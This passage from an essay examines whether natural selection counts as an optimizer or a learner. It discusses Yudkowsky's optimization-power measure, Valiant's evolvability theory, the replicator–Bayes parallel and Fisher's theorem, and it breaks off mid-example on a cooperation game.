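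Yudkowsky replied to Legg that people were confusing how hard a problem feels, how much power a solution displays and how much intelligence went into finding it. How hard a problem feels depends on who is looking, because the space of DNA sequences has different neighbours and slopes for selection than for a human engineer. On a smooth slope, selection moves in small steps, while a human might calculate where the slope leads and jump there. Yudkowsky preferred a measure that uses random choice as its baseline and makes no assumptions about the searcher.

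This is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it limits what the measure can prove. Finding the all-ones genome displays 20 bits of power whether or not the landscape slopes, and whether the finder was clever or merely persistent. A high score for the eye therefore shows that something other than chance was at work, but not that it was intelligent. Yudkowsky never claimed that a high score was enough for intelligence, which he said also required breadth and efficiency.

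### The bee, the beaver and the graduate student

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. He compared Deep Blue to a bee, which builds hives but not dams, and a beaver, which builds dams but not hives. A human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength.

Yudkowsky then asked whether evolution is intelligent, and he rated it highly for breadth. Evolution produced both the bee and the beaver. A gene can affect survival through the chemistry of a cell, the shape of a wing or the behaviour of a mate, and selection will act on the result in every case. He thought that humans were somewhat better at working across domains, but that evolution had the same general ability.

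Yudkowsky thought evolution was dreadfully inefficient. To find out what a mutation does, evolution has to build the organism and let it live or die. A human designer can skip most of this. Yudkowsky cited the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that an hour of one graduate student's work can achieve what a billion years of evolution could not. He explained that the student "abstracts over the search space". She rules out or selects whole classes of organisms together rather than imagining quadrillions of them one by one, much as the solver with 20 sites rules out half the remaining genomes with each flip. He concluded that evolution is "the degenerate case of design with intelligence equal to zero".

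He also anticipated the reply that evolution must be efficient because it produced humans. He answered that Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, although its programmers could not have.

The mechanism of selection is general, but the breadth of any single population is much less certain. In the example with 20 sites, the parent-and-child method works on any landscape that slopes the right way, and it needs no knowledge of why the landscape does so. The solver who assumes independence lacks this generality. But the bee and the beaver come from separate lineages, and neither lineage had to solve the other's problem.

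### Is it zero or only a small number?

Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Taken literally, this definition gives evolution a score above zero, because its optimization power is above zero and its resources, though vast, are finite. In the 20-site example, the parent-and-child method gets about 0.15 bits per try, and the blind sampler gets about 0.00002. If the parent-and-child method scored zero, the scale would have no lower score for the blind sampler, which is thousands of times worse.

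Yudkowsky himself relied on this difference in *Optimization* when he answered creationists, who argue that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. He agreed that it wouldn't, but argued that natural selection works differently because it keeps the chance mutations that help and builds on them.

Yudkowsky imagined what human engineers could do with evolution's advantages, which he put at 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments. If all $10^{44}$ experiments were blind draws, the best would typically score about 146 bits. A DNA base is one of four letters, so it is worth two bits, and 146 bits is enough to find one exact sequence of 73 bases. A bacterial genome can have four million bases. Many different sequences would do the same job, so most bases are worth less than two bits each. But if they averaged even a thousandth of a bit, the whole genome would be worth 4,000 bits,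 far more than blind draws could reach in the history of life.

Yudkowsky may instead have used "zero" to mean the amount of thought that goes into each new candidate. A human designer thinks of a candidate, reasons about whether it will work and then tests it. Natural selection is something like that process with only the testing left. The claim that no thought goes into each candidate is defensible as a description of how selection works, but it isn't a measurement of efficiency. The candidates are still partly informed, though. Each child is a copy of a parent that survived, so it starts from everything the lineage has accumulated, and only the changes are random.

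The literal zero is therefore best read as an exaggeration. Yudkowsky's other statements are more careful. In *Optimization* he called evolution "stupid by human standards", which leaves open how it compares with anything else. He also admitted that humans still can't build a butterfly, but he expected human engineers to overtake evolution because they use much less time and material.

### The trouble with dividing by resources

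Tim Tyler, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, objected that the power measure ignores the number of trials. If the number of trials doesn't matter, he said, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and so cannot miss the best one. Critics raised the same objection in *How to measure optimisation power*, and the reply was that limits on resources already affect the outcome. A machine whose exhaustive search would take a century will achieve nothing, and so score nothing, if someone is going to smash it in a year.

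The critic largely accepted this but pointed out that the score describes a particular system, with its hardware and time limit, and not an algorithm in the abstract. Exhaustive search, for example, gets a different score after ten minutes than after ten years. Likewise, optimization power belongs to a population of a given size after a given number of generations, not to natural selection as a mechanism. A larger or older population might have more.

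Dividing by resources was meant to correct for this, but it makes a blind sampler seem less intelligent the longer it runs, because the sampler's power grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries. A sampler that makes 1,024 tries can expect to reach about 10 bits, or roughly a hundredth of a bit per try. After a million tries it can expect about 20 bits, or a fifty-thousandth of a bit per try. By this measure it has become about 500 times less intelligent, although it is doing exactly what it did before. One reader of Yudkowsky's definition objected that giving people more money than they can use well doesn't make them stupider. Another answered that only the resources needed for the task should count. That helps when a task has a definite end, as the search for all ones does, but evolution has no such end, so it would always look worse the longer it ran.

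Yudkowsky called the division "handwaving" and said its real purpose was to make people consider the resources used. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but he thought the second was probably the better design.

The economist Robin Hanson thought that his own field might do better, since economists measure productivity all the time. They use a production function, which gives the output to expect from each possible combination of inputs. It replaces a single ratio with a whole curve, so one can see what an extra unit of input would add at any point. For the 20-site example, the curves look like this:

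| Average number of ones in the best genome so far | After 5 tries | After 21 tries | After 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind sampler | 12.6 | 14.2 | 14.9 |
| Parent and child | 11.3 | 14.5 | 17.3 |
| Solver who knows that sites are independent | 12 | 20 | 20 |

After five tries, the blind sampler is ahead of both other methods. It has had five independent chances to get lucky, while the parent-and-child method has spent four of its five tries making small changes to an ordinary genome. By 21 tries the two are almost level. By 50 the parent-and-child method is well ahead, and the gap keeps widening for some time, because it builds on its gains while the blind sampler starts again with each try. No single number could describe the methods fairly, because their ranking depends on how long they run. The comparison also suggests why selection might look stupid over a short period and impressive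 over a long one.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded that production functions solved his problem. The slope of the curve, he noted, is still an amount of output divided by an amount of input. A real process also has several inputs. Economists compare them using market prices, but whoever sets the prices still has to compare the inputs. If a mind gives up two units of processing power for one unit of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is really worth twice as much or whether the mind is bad at using its processor. With natural selection there are no trades to observe, since no population chooses between more generations and more offspring.

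He was willing to settle for ranking systems by what they achieve with the same resources, even if some pairs could not be ranked. This seems the best option. It ranks the solver above the parent-and-child method, and that method above blind sampling, if the search is long enough. It would presumably rank human engineers above evolution on most problems, though nobody can run the comparison with $10^{44}$ experiments.

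### Which resources?

Even ranking optimizers at equal resources requires deciding which resources to hold equal. Suppose that a blind sampler can create 1,048,576 random genomes at the same time. It then has a 63% chance of producing at least one genome that is all ones in a single generation. The parent-and-child method, with one child per generation, needs about 130 generations. The blind sampler is therefore far worse if we count organisms, but far better if we count generations. Tyler listed both the number of trials and the number that must happen one after another as common ways to judge an optimizer. In real populations, many trials happen at once, so the two counts can differ enormously.

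The comparison also depends on what we count on the human side. The solver's 21 tries do not include whatever work it took to learn that the sites act independently. The graduate student's hour leaves out her education, the history of biology and the evolution of her brain. Yudkowsky was aware of this, and told one commenter that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science to build. As an alternative to counting resources, he suggested asking how much earlier mental work a result required. If we count everything that made humans possible, their total includes most of the resources evolution used, and they can hardly come out as more efficient overall.

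But a comparison between a student and the process that took billions of years to produce her should rest on how much each can add from now on. Hanson's curves are more useful here than Yudkowsky's ratio because they separate the next unit of progress from all the units before it. Yudkowsky observed that five hundred years of science were only beginning to balance a billion years of biology. The recent human gains came much faster, and probably required building and testing fewer things. His claim that humans are much more efficient designers therefore holds even though they depend on evolution's earlier work, provided that he means efficiency at the margin.

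One commenter defined a resource as something that can't be used for one goal if it is used for another, which complicates the comparison with a human engineer. An engineer's time clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear that a dead tadpole does. The tadpoles that a population loses were not being saved for another project, so there was no reason to economise on them. We can still count them, and a human who needed as many trials would be a poor engineer. But the word "waste" describes what we would lose by using the same method, since selection has no aim of avoiding these deaths.

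### What later work repaired

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, published in 2023, made the power measure's baseline explicit. It replaces the count of possible outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the optimizer does nothing or does something standard. Two bits then always mean that the default had a one-in-four chance of doing at least as well. The paper also distinguishes the power of an outcome from that of an action, which can have several possible outcomes. An action's power is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely each outcome is given the action.

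Averaging removes one oddity of the original measure. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight positions, only one of which is the solution. The machine gets 3 bits for solving the puzzle once and 6 bits for solving it twice, though it has not improved. Similarly, if two lineages independently evolve similar eyes, their total score doubles though selection is no better at producing eyes, while the average per attempt stays the same.

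A harder problem is that the measure depends only on the order of outcomes, not on how far apart they are. Suppose there are three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, and each is equally likely by default. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and its power is about 0.58 bits. Another gives an even chance of the best and the worst, and its average power is about 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher, although it is worth only 2 on average and the safe action is worth 3.

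A type that always leaves three offspring will outgrow a type that leaves none or four with equal probability. Fitness is an average, so anyone applying the power measure to selection should rank types by fitness rather than individuals by how many offspring they happen to produce.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to include the size of the differences by asking how much of the expected value, above the worst possible outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This failed because anyone can invent a terrible outcome that never happens and push the score as close to zero as they like. The same project then listed six properties that a good measure should have, including that the score should be zero when an action leaves the expected value unchanged and that a higher expected value should always give a higher score. It found that any measure with all six properties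 is just expected value on a different scale, which would make it useless as a separate idea.

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping one of the properties, the rule that the score of a mixture of actions must be the average of their separate scores. His measure scores an action by the smallest disturbance to the default that would do at least as well. If an action disturbs the world a great deal but a much smaller change would have been as good, it gets credit only for the smaller change.

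These repairs may be unnecessary for natural selection. Alex Altair, who has argued for defining optimization by orderings alone, replied that only an agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, because it has to choose between gambles. Selection makes no such choices, since mutations simply occur and some of their carriers die. If Altair is right, selection can be an optimizer in the full sense without being an agent, and the original measure suits it fairly well if outcomes are ordered by fitness.

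Measuring selection's optimization does require a default distribution, and it isn't obvious what that should be. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter said that finding the right default was practically the whole problem. A reply proposed a controlled experiment. To measure a robot that tidies rooms, one would set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in only one of them. If the room would become tidy without the robot one time in 2,048, the robot scores 11 bits.

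For natural selection, the corresponding control is a population that starts with the same genomes and mutates in the same way, but in which an experimenter picks the parents at random. Using this control can change the scores a good deal. Suppose that a genome in the 20-site example already has 18 ones. Without selection, a single mutated child has about one chance in 1,000 of having all 20. If selection then preserves such a child, the all-ones genome scores about 10 bits against this control, compared with 20 bits against a genome drawn at random. The other 10 bits come from whatever produced the 18 ones, which may have been earlier selection, biased mutation or luck.

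## The view that evolving populations learn

Some biologists, psychologists and computer scientists say that a population literally learns when it keeps something from its past, as one has when its best genome already has 18 ones out of 20. Part of their case is that selection changes the make-up of a population by the same formula that a careful reasoner uses to revise beliefs. Some lifeless mixtures also follow this formula, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Better evidence comes from work on which problems a population could solve in a feasible time, and on how past selection can change the variants that arise next.

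### Schull's intelligent species

In *Are species intelligent?*, Schull (1990) made a claim about species rather than about selection itself. He proposed that plant and animal species process information in such a complex, integrated and adaptive way that scientists might benefit from considering them intelligent. He drew an analogy between learning in organisms and evolution in species, and he also relied on two changes in how scientists talked. Biologists had begun to describe a species as an individual with a location in space and time, instead of as a class like "red things". Psychologists and computer scientists had begun to credit animals and machines with cognitive abilities because of how they solved problems. If machines can be judged by how they solve problems, it seems fair to judge species the same way.

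For the test, Schull used the "adaptive landscape" of Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics. On this imaginary map, each point is a combination of genes, and its height is that combination's fitness. Selection moves a population uphill, but only to the top of the nearest hill. Suppose nearly all members of a population carry the combination *ab*, with a fitness of 1.0. *AB* has a fitness of 1.1, but either *A* or *B* alone has only 0.9. *AB* is only two mutations away, but selection tends to remove carriers of the first mutation before the second arises.

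Animals face a similar problem when they see food through a fence and can reach it only by first walking away from the food. Psychologists have long used such detours to test animal intelligence, and some animals just run back and forth along the fence. We can use the fitness landscape to ask whether a species is any better at making detours.

Wright thought that a population could cross a valley of lower fitness to reach a higher hill. Crow (1994), in *Sewall Wright*, explains Wright's view that evolution has its best opportunity in a large population made up of many partly isolated local groups. In a small group, *A* may become common by luck despite its cost. If *B* then appears, the group climbs the higher hill, and its descendants can spread *AB* to the rest. Crow calls the theory controversial but very influential. Selection experiments have not shown that divided populations respond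 better than single large ones, and biologists find it very hard to establish that any real adaptation arose by crossing a valley. Wright's theory therefore only weakly supports the idea that species are good at detours.

One of Schull's other reasons for thinking that species compare very favourably with intelligent animals was that the development of individuals interacts with the evolution of the species. If animals can learn a useful trick, those born with a head start will learn it sooner and leave more offspring, so over many generations the trick may become easier to learn or even inborn. Dennett, who had commented on Schull in *Teaching an old dog new tricks* (1990), later credited him with the idea that a species can "see" improvements through its members' exploration. This is probably Schull's best argument, but much of the intelligence it describes belongs to the members. A species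 whose members could not vary their growth or behaviour would get no such help.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed about twenty comments with Schull's article. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd accused Schull, in the title of her comment, of attacking "neo-Darwinian straw men". Her criticism has some merit, because orthodox population genetics models already included divided populations and selection at several levels. If Schull's species do nothing beyond what these models describe, calling them intelligent doesn't identify a new mechanism.

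The psychologist James Kalat called his comment *Species intelligence: Analogy without homology*. Biologists call two structures homologous if they descend from the same ancestral structure, and merely analogous if they do similar work without that shared origin, like the wings of birds and insects. Insects can still fly even though their wings evolved separately from those of birds. Likewise, the lack of homology between species and brains would count against Schull only if intelligence required a particular origin or particular parts.

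Another psychologist, J. David Smith, told readers to look for "genetic knowledge structures". He cited studies of chess masters, who see familiar groups of pieces where beginners see separate pieces. Similarly, a species would need to hold useful combinations of traits as reusable units, which is much more demanding than having many good adaptations.

Michael Ghiselin, who had himself argued that species are individuals, asked in his title whether libraries are intelligent. A library stores a lot of knowledge without knowing any of it. Unlike an ordinary library, a species copies what works and drops what doesn't. But most people would still hesitate to call a library intelligent if it did the same by buying extra copies of popular books and throwing out unread ones.

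Schull subtitled his reply *Not a yes or no question*. This fits any definition on which intelligence comes in degrees, but such a definition still needs a scale to measure them. Later work described what a population learns, and how quickly, more precisely than Schull's comparison did.

### Selection as a way of updating beliefs

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising confidence in a set of hypotheses when evidence arrives. You multiply your confidence in each hypothesis by the probability that it gave to the evidence, known as its likelihood. You then divide by the total, so that the new figures add up to 1. Selection does the same arithmetic with frequencies. If $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ in the population, $f_i$ is its fitness and $\bar{f}$ is the average fitness, then its share in the next generation is

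$$x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar{f}}$$

The discrete replicator equation is a standard model of selection. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched its terms one by one with those of Bayes' theorem. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently found the same correspondence.

Suppose 10% of a population belongs to a type with fitness 1.5, and the rest have fitness 1.0. The average fitness is 1.05, so the type's share rises to 0.15/1.05, or 0.143. Now suppose you have a biased coin. You think there is a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time and a 90% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. If you toss it once and get heads, your confidence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.06/0.42, which is also 0.143. Unlike a fitness, a likelihood can't exceed 1, but only the ratio matters, and 0.6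 to 0.4 is the same as 1.5 to 1.

| Bayesian inference | Selection | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier confidence in the hypothesis | Present share of the type | 0.10 |
| Its likelihood, relative to the alternative | Its fitness, relative to the rest | 1.5 |
| Average relative likelihood | Average relative fitness | 1.05 |
| Revised confidence | Share in the next generation | 0.143 |

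The match continues if we repeat the process. Ten generations of selection bring the type to 86.5% of the population, the same figure your confidence reaches after ten heads in a row.

Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation in a fluctuating environment. He was mainly interested in cases where every available hypothesis is wrong. Under certain conditions, confidence then concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. In the same way, selection drives a population towards the best types it already contains and reduces its diversity. In Lewontin's flask, the strain that divides every 20 minutes will take over, but selection alone will never produce one that divides every 15 minutes.

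In a fluctuating environment, the type with the highest average logarithm of fitness does best, because growth factors multiply from year to year. If good and bad years are equally common, a type that triples in good years and shrinks to three tenths in bad ones has an average fitness of 1.65. But after one year of each it is at 0.9 of its original size, so it loses to a type that holds steady. A hypothesis that is sometimes badly wrong loses out for the same reason.

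The formula proves little, because it also applies to a jar of radioactive atoms. Suppose 10% of the atoms are of an isotope of which 75% survive each hour, and the rest are of an isotope of which 50% survive. After one hour, the first isotope makes up 0.075/0.525 of the surviving atoms, which is again 0.143. After ten hours it makes up 86.5%. The jar has carried out the same calculation as the population and the coin-tosser, but nobody would say that it had learned anything. Harper emphasises that the replicator equation requires no biological assumptions, so we should expect it to apply to lifeless things.

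One obvious difference is that atoms leave no offspring. Another is that the isotopes decay at practically the same rates wherever the jar is, so their proportions record only how much time has passed. The RNA strands in Lewontin's example did respond to their surroundings, so someone who sampled them afterwards could work out whether the inhibitor had been present. But responding in a way that leaves such evidence isn't enough for learning either. A river sorts gravel by the strength of the current, and a geologist can estimate the current from the gravel without supposing that the river learned it.

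The parallel also has a formal limit. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, treated each strategy in a two-player game as a hypothesis about what the opponent will do. They proved that, with payoffs in their usual form, this works only if neither player has a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does. A hypothesis's probabilities must sum to 1, so if it gives rain a higher probability than its rival does, it must give dry weather a lower one. A strategy can dominate the others because its payoffs don't have to sum to a fixed total.

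If one strain of bacteria outgrows another in every kind of broth, we can treat the two strains as rival predictions about which broth will come next only by inventing a broth that never occurs and in which the slower strain would win. The formula still gives the right frequencies for the strains, but the "hypotheses" are no longer about anything in the environment.

Mutation fits the parallel surprisingly well. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) compares a mutating population to a forecaster tracking a hidden state that can change between observations. If 1% of each type's offspring switch to the other type, the share of 0.143 in the example becomes 0.150. You would get the same figure if you thought there was a 1% chance that someone had swapped your coin for the other kind after the toss. But these mutations only turn the listed types into one another.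 Bayes' theorem doesn't supply hypotheses that nobody has thought of, so a theory of what populations can learn has to include where new variants come from.

### What selection could learn in a feasible time

In 2009, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a theory that treats evolution as a restricted kind of machine learning. He wanted to know which abilities could evolve with realistic numbers of organisms and generations. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) sets out his definitions.

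The theory models an organism as a rule for responding to its surroundings. Suppose a cell can detect $n$ chemical signals, each present or absent, and must either make a certain protein or not. For every combination of signals, one response is best, and the list of these responses is the "ideal function". An organism scores +1 for each correct response and −1 for each wrong one. Its performance is its average score over the conditions it meets, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than tossing a coin.

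In each generation, a mutation procedure generates a limited number of variants, and each variant encounters a limited number of conditions. If any variants perform noticeably better than the parent, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a variant that does about equally well may replace it. A class of ideal functions is *evolvable* if some mutation procedure can bring the population close to perfect performance for every function in the class. The numbers of generations, variants and trials must also grow no faster than a fixed power of $n$, the number of signals. With 100 signals, for example, $n^2$ is only 10,000, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$, which is too many for any population.

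*Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) reports that Valiant proved that rules calling for a response only if certain signals are all present are evolvable when all combinations of signals are equally common. Suppose the ideal is to respond when signals 1 and 2 are both present. An organism that requires only signal 3 has a performance of 0, one that requires signals 1 and 3 has 0.5, and one that requires all three has 0.75. Dropping signal 3 then raises performance to 1. Each step adds or removes one signal and brings an immediate advantage.

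Valiant also proved that parity functions are not evolvable under the same conditions. A parity function calls for a response when an odd number of the signals in a certain set are present. An organism that tracks the right set except for one signal has a performance of exactly 0, the same as one that tracks an entirely wrong set. With ten signals there are 1,024 possible sets, and one has a performance of 1 while all the others have 0. This is like the 20-site landscape in which only the all-ones genome has an advantage.

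A cleverer mutation procedure wouldn't help much. For any response rule, the squares of its performances against all 1,024 parity functions add up to 1, so the rule can score 0.1 or more against at most 100 of them. With 100 signals there are about $10^{30}$ parity functions, and the limit is still 100, so testing a variant reveals almost nothing about which function is the ideal one. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) connects this with the general result that no efficient algorithm can learn parity from such averages, and that a function must be learnable this way to evolve.

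Parity is easy for a student who can write down individual cases. Each case, together with the correct response, gives her an equation about which signals matter. With 100 signals, she needs little more than 100 random cases to identify the ones that matter, if none of the cases contain errors. Selection can't use this method because an organism's responses to individual cases affect the next generation only through its total number of offspring.

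Vitaly Feldman showed that this restriction describes evolvability exactly. A population in Valiant's theory can learn the same things as a learner allowed only "correlational statistical queries". Such a learner proposes a response rule and receives an estimate of how well it agrees, on average, with the ideal one. Valiant had already seen that this learner can imitate an evolving population by asking about each variant. Feldman proved the converse, that for any learner of this kind, one can design a mutation procedure in which the variants encode the learner's queries and the survivors encode the answers.

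The equivalence gives "selection learns" a precise meaning, but we learn more from it about what can't evolve than about what can. The proof that a class is evolvable may use any efficient mutation procedure, however artificial, and copying errors in DNA need not work like that. The negative result is stronger because it rules out every such procedure, though it applies only as the number of signals grows. With just two signals, a cell could easily evolve to respond when exactly one is present, since there are few possibilities to try.

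Valiant's basic model also allows performance to fall along the way, which could be fatal to a real population. Steady improvement was known to be possible only for a few narrow classes until *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) showed that it was possible for everything statistical queries can learn, if the mix of conditions is fixed. Feldman did not know how to extend this method to a mutation procedure that must work for every possible mix, which would be more realistic. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* reports that few people have checked any of this by simulation.

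Despite these limits, a population in Valiant's theory can respond correctly to combinations of signals that its ancestors never met, which the jar of isotopes cannot do. With 100 signals, its members will meet only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. But if the ideal rule depends on two signals and the population finds that rule, its descendants will respond correctly to the rest. By Dearborn's standard of profiting by experience, this is a good reason to call the population a learner. It is a rather limited learner, because it learns from totals and uses up organisms in each test.

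### Learning in the connections between genes

In Valiant's theory, whoever writes the proof chooses the mutation procedure. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argued that evolution itself can improve the supply of variants. Learning theory explains how small adjustments can store knowledge from past experience that directs later behaviour towards good outcomes. They thought new results linking evolution with learning might explain how evolution could do the same, starting from random variation. Their central case is selection on the connections between genes, which they compared to learning in a neural network.

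Genes switch one another on and off, and a small change in these connections can have large effects. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes an experiment on fruit flies in which a gene called *Eyeless* became active in the wing. Eye-like structures grew there, with light-sensitive cells but without the nerve connections needed for sight. Activating this one gene set off an existing programme of development, so the fly did not have to evolve a second eye from scratch.

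A two-gene example shows how selection could store something in such connections. Each gene can be on (+1) or off (−1), and the environment alternates between favouring both on and favouring both off. Selection on the setting of either gene pushes it up in one period and down in the next, so no lasting change accumulates. But a connection that makes the second gene copy the first is useful in both periods, since (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) are both +1, so selection keeps strengthening it.

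This matches a simple rule for training neural networks, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens the connection between two units when they are active together. Selection has the same effect on a population without adjusting the connections directly, because organisms with slightly stronger connections leave more offspring. Once the connection is strong, a mutation that switches the first gene also switches the second. Mutations are still random, but they now tend to produce combinations that have worked before instead of mixed ones, which never worked.

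This is close to the "genetic knowledge structure" that Smith had asked for. It also distinguishes a population from the jar more clearly than the Bayesian formula does, because selection on connections changes what later mutations can do, whereas an hour of decay changes the proportions in the jar but not how the remaining atoms will decay.

This process involves no foresight, because each strengthening of the connection has to be beneficial when it happens. If the environment later favours one gene on and the other off, the connection becomes a handicap. Whether such structure can form is a separate question from whether it helps a population in conditions it has never met, which simulations and experiments have tested.

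Watson and Szathmáry presented their thesis as an opinion and suggested that it might solve three puzzles: how populations become better at evolving, how ecological communities become organised, and how separate individuals combine into a new kind of individual, as single cells did when they first formed bodies. Applying the thesis to communities extends the idea furthest, because a forest doesn't usually produce daughter forests that inherit its pattern of relationships between species, so natural selection among forests can't adjust those relationships.

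Watson returned to this difficulty with the biologist Michael Levin in *The Collective Intelligence of Evolution and Development* (2023). They argued that individual and collective intelligence are more alike than they look, and that neural-network models can describe both. A brain is also a collection of cells, none of which is in charge. This answers the objection that a population can't learn because it has no central learner, much as Dennett's comparison of neurons with termites does. But it doesn't show that any particular collection learns, which would require evidence that its experience changes its connections in ways that improve what it does later.

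The vertebrate immune system is a collection that passes this test. As Erden describes it, white blood cells carry many different receptors, and a cell whose receptor fits an invading virus or bacterium multiplies. Its descendants vary through mutation, and those that fit better multiply more. Some of these cells remain after the infection and respond to a later one. Variation and selection among cells produce what immunologists call memory. But this happens inside a body that has evolved to make the right cells multiply, and a wild population has nothing comparable around it.

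### The free-energy argument

Erden also asked directly whether evolution is intelligent. The argument starts from the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to describe how living things maintain themselves. An organism stays alive by preserving its internal order. In mathematical terms, this means keeping a quantity called free energy low. Free energy is roughly an upper limit on how surprising the organism's observations are, given its internal model of its surroundings.

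An organism can do this by changing its model to fit its observations, acting to get observations that fit its model, or looking for observations that will teach it most. A lizard, for example, might learn that a rock turns cold after sunset, move to a warmer rock, or investigate an unfamiliar one to find out how long it stays warm. Erden regards these three activities together as a plausible definition of intelligence that doesn't require consciousness. On this definition, anything alive is intelligent to some degree.

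The argument then extends from organisms to evolution. Every organism keeps its own entropy, or disorder, low. The entropies of independent systems add up, so the living part of the biosphere as a whole also keeps its entropy low. Evolution governs this living whole. If keeping entropy low makes an organism intelligent, then perhaps evolution is intelligent too. Erden calls this discussion "inherently speculative", says it needs a more thorough formal analysis, and declines to give a definite verdict.

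The caution is justified. Adding the entropies requires organisms to be independent, but they eat, infect and mate with one another, and a rabbit is part of a fox's environment. Even if the entropies did add up, a whole need not share the abilities of its parts. For example, every driver in a traffic jam may be planning a route without the jam itself planning one. The argument also doesn't show that what holds for the living world holds for the process that shaped it.

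Selection also fits some parts of Erden's definition better than others. A changing gene pool resembles a model that adjusts to observations, as the Bayesian parallel suggests. Animals that migrate or build nests seek out or create conditions that suit them, though the animals do this, not the population. The search for informative observations is the hardest part to find in selection. A scientist may run an experiment that she expects to fail because the failure would settle a question, but nothing in Lewontin's three conditions makes a population try a variant for what the result would reveal.

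## The view that selection has no goal

Yudkowsky's score for optimization and Valiant's theory of learning both require a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, and biologists usually assume that fitness provides one. Some critics argue that selection doesn't move living things towards fitness or anything else. If they are right, selection isn't an optimizer, let alone an intelligent one. They have a good case that nothing in the process represents or seeks a goal. Selection may still have a reliable direction, depending on the population, but in some populations it lowers average fitness generation after generation.

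### Nothing is trying to be fit

*Evolution is an observation, not a process*, a dialogue posted on an internet forum, argues bluntly that selection has no goal. One speaker thinks that evolution must be optimizing something, and the other asks which form of life has been most successful. There are 8 billion people but over 30 billion chickens, and about 20 quadrillion ants, though the ants belong to thousands of species. Counting genes would favour a water flea that has 25% more of them than we do. The second speaker concludes that nothing in the system is trying to be fit, and the author adds that anyone who calls a process an optimizer should say exactly what it optimizes. One reader answered that selection optimizes for something that slowly changes. Another said that selection is as much an active force as gravity, and the author conceded the point.

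Fitness compares types within a population, so it doesn't rank chickens against ants, and biologists don't need it to. If selection has a goal, then, it has a different one in every population, and the goals conflict. For example, selection favours gazelles that outrun cheetahs and cheetahs that catch gazelles. After a thousand generations both may be faster, with just as many chases ending in a kill. All life together is therefore the least plausible candidate for a single optimizer, because lineages so often gain at each other's expense.

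The conflict can also occur within a single organism. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, stop the plant from making pollen. These genes usually pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen, so stopping pollen production doesn't reduce their transmission and may increase it if the plant makes more seeds instead. Genes in the nucleus pass through both seeds and pollen, so selection favours those that restore pollen production.

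Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, holds that evolution produced the human brain with no objective function, reward or designer, and proposes developing artificial intelligence in the same way, with programs that persist or dissolve according to an equation for the energy they use. Zare admits that the equation is a designed criterion for selection, even though no program represents it. Natural environments impose criteria too, although nobody wrote them down. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, list "implicit multi-objectivity" among the strengths of biological evolution. This description seems more accurate than saying that evolution has no objective. A gazelle has to escape cheetahs, find food and resist disease, and selection acts on the combined result.

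One proposal from 2024 is to settle the matter by adding a "no teleology" condition to the definition of natural selection, where teleology means direction towards a goal. Lewontin's three conditions don't rule out goals, so a dairy herd can meet all three even when a farmer with a goal decides which cows breed. The new condition would usefully separate natural selection from breeding. But it couldn't show that the process in the wild has no goal, because it only establishes what we call that process if it has none.

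### Fisher's theorem

In his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, Fisher stated that the rate of increase in a population's mean fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely values are spread around their average, and it can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that selection has a direction and can never lower mean fitness. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the disorder of an isolated system never decreases.

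Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, gives a version for populations with separate generations:

$$\Delta_F \bar{W} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar{W}}$$

Here $\bar{W}$ is the mean fitness and $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance in fitness that comes from adding up the average effect of each gene. A gene's average effect is roughly how much fitness would change if a randomly chosen organism had one more copy of it. The small $F$ means that this is the change as Fisher defined it, which is not always the whole change.

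The formula is exact for the population used earlier to illustrate Bayes' theorem, in which 10% belong to a type with fitness 1.5 and the rest have fitness 1.0. If every type breeds true, all the variance between types is additive. The mean fitness is 1.05 and the variance is 0.0225, so the formula predicts that the mean will rise by 0.0225/1.05, or 0.021. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 14.3% of the population and the mean is 1.071, as predicted. The formula holds here because each type's fitness stays the same while the proportions change.

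### When selection lowers fitness

In many populations, an organism's fitness depends on what the others do. Suppose that organisms meet in random pairs, that each either cooperates or defects, and that offspring behave as their parents did. If both cooperate, each leaves three offspring. If both defect, each leaves one. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector leaves five and the cooperator none.

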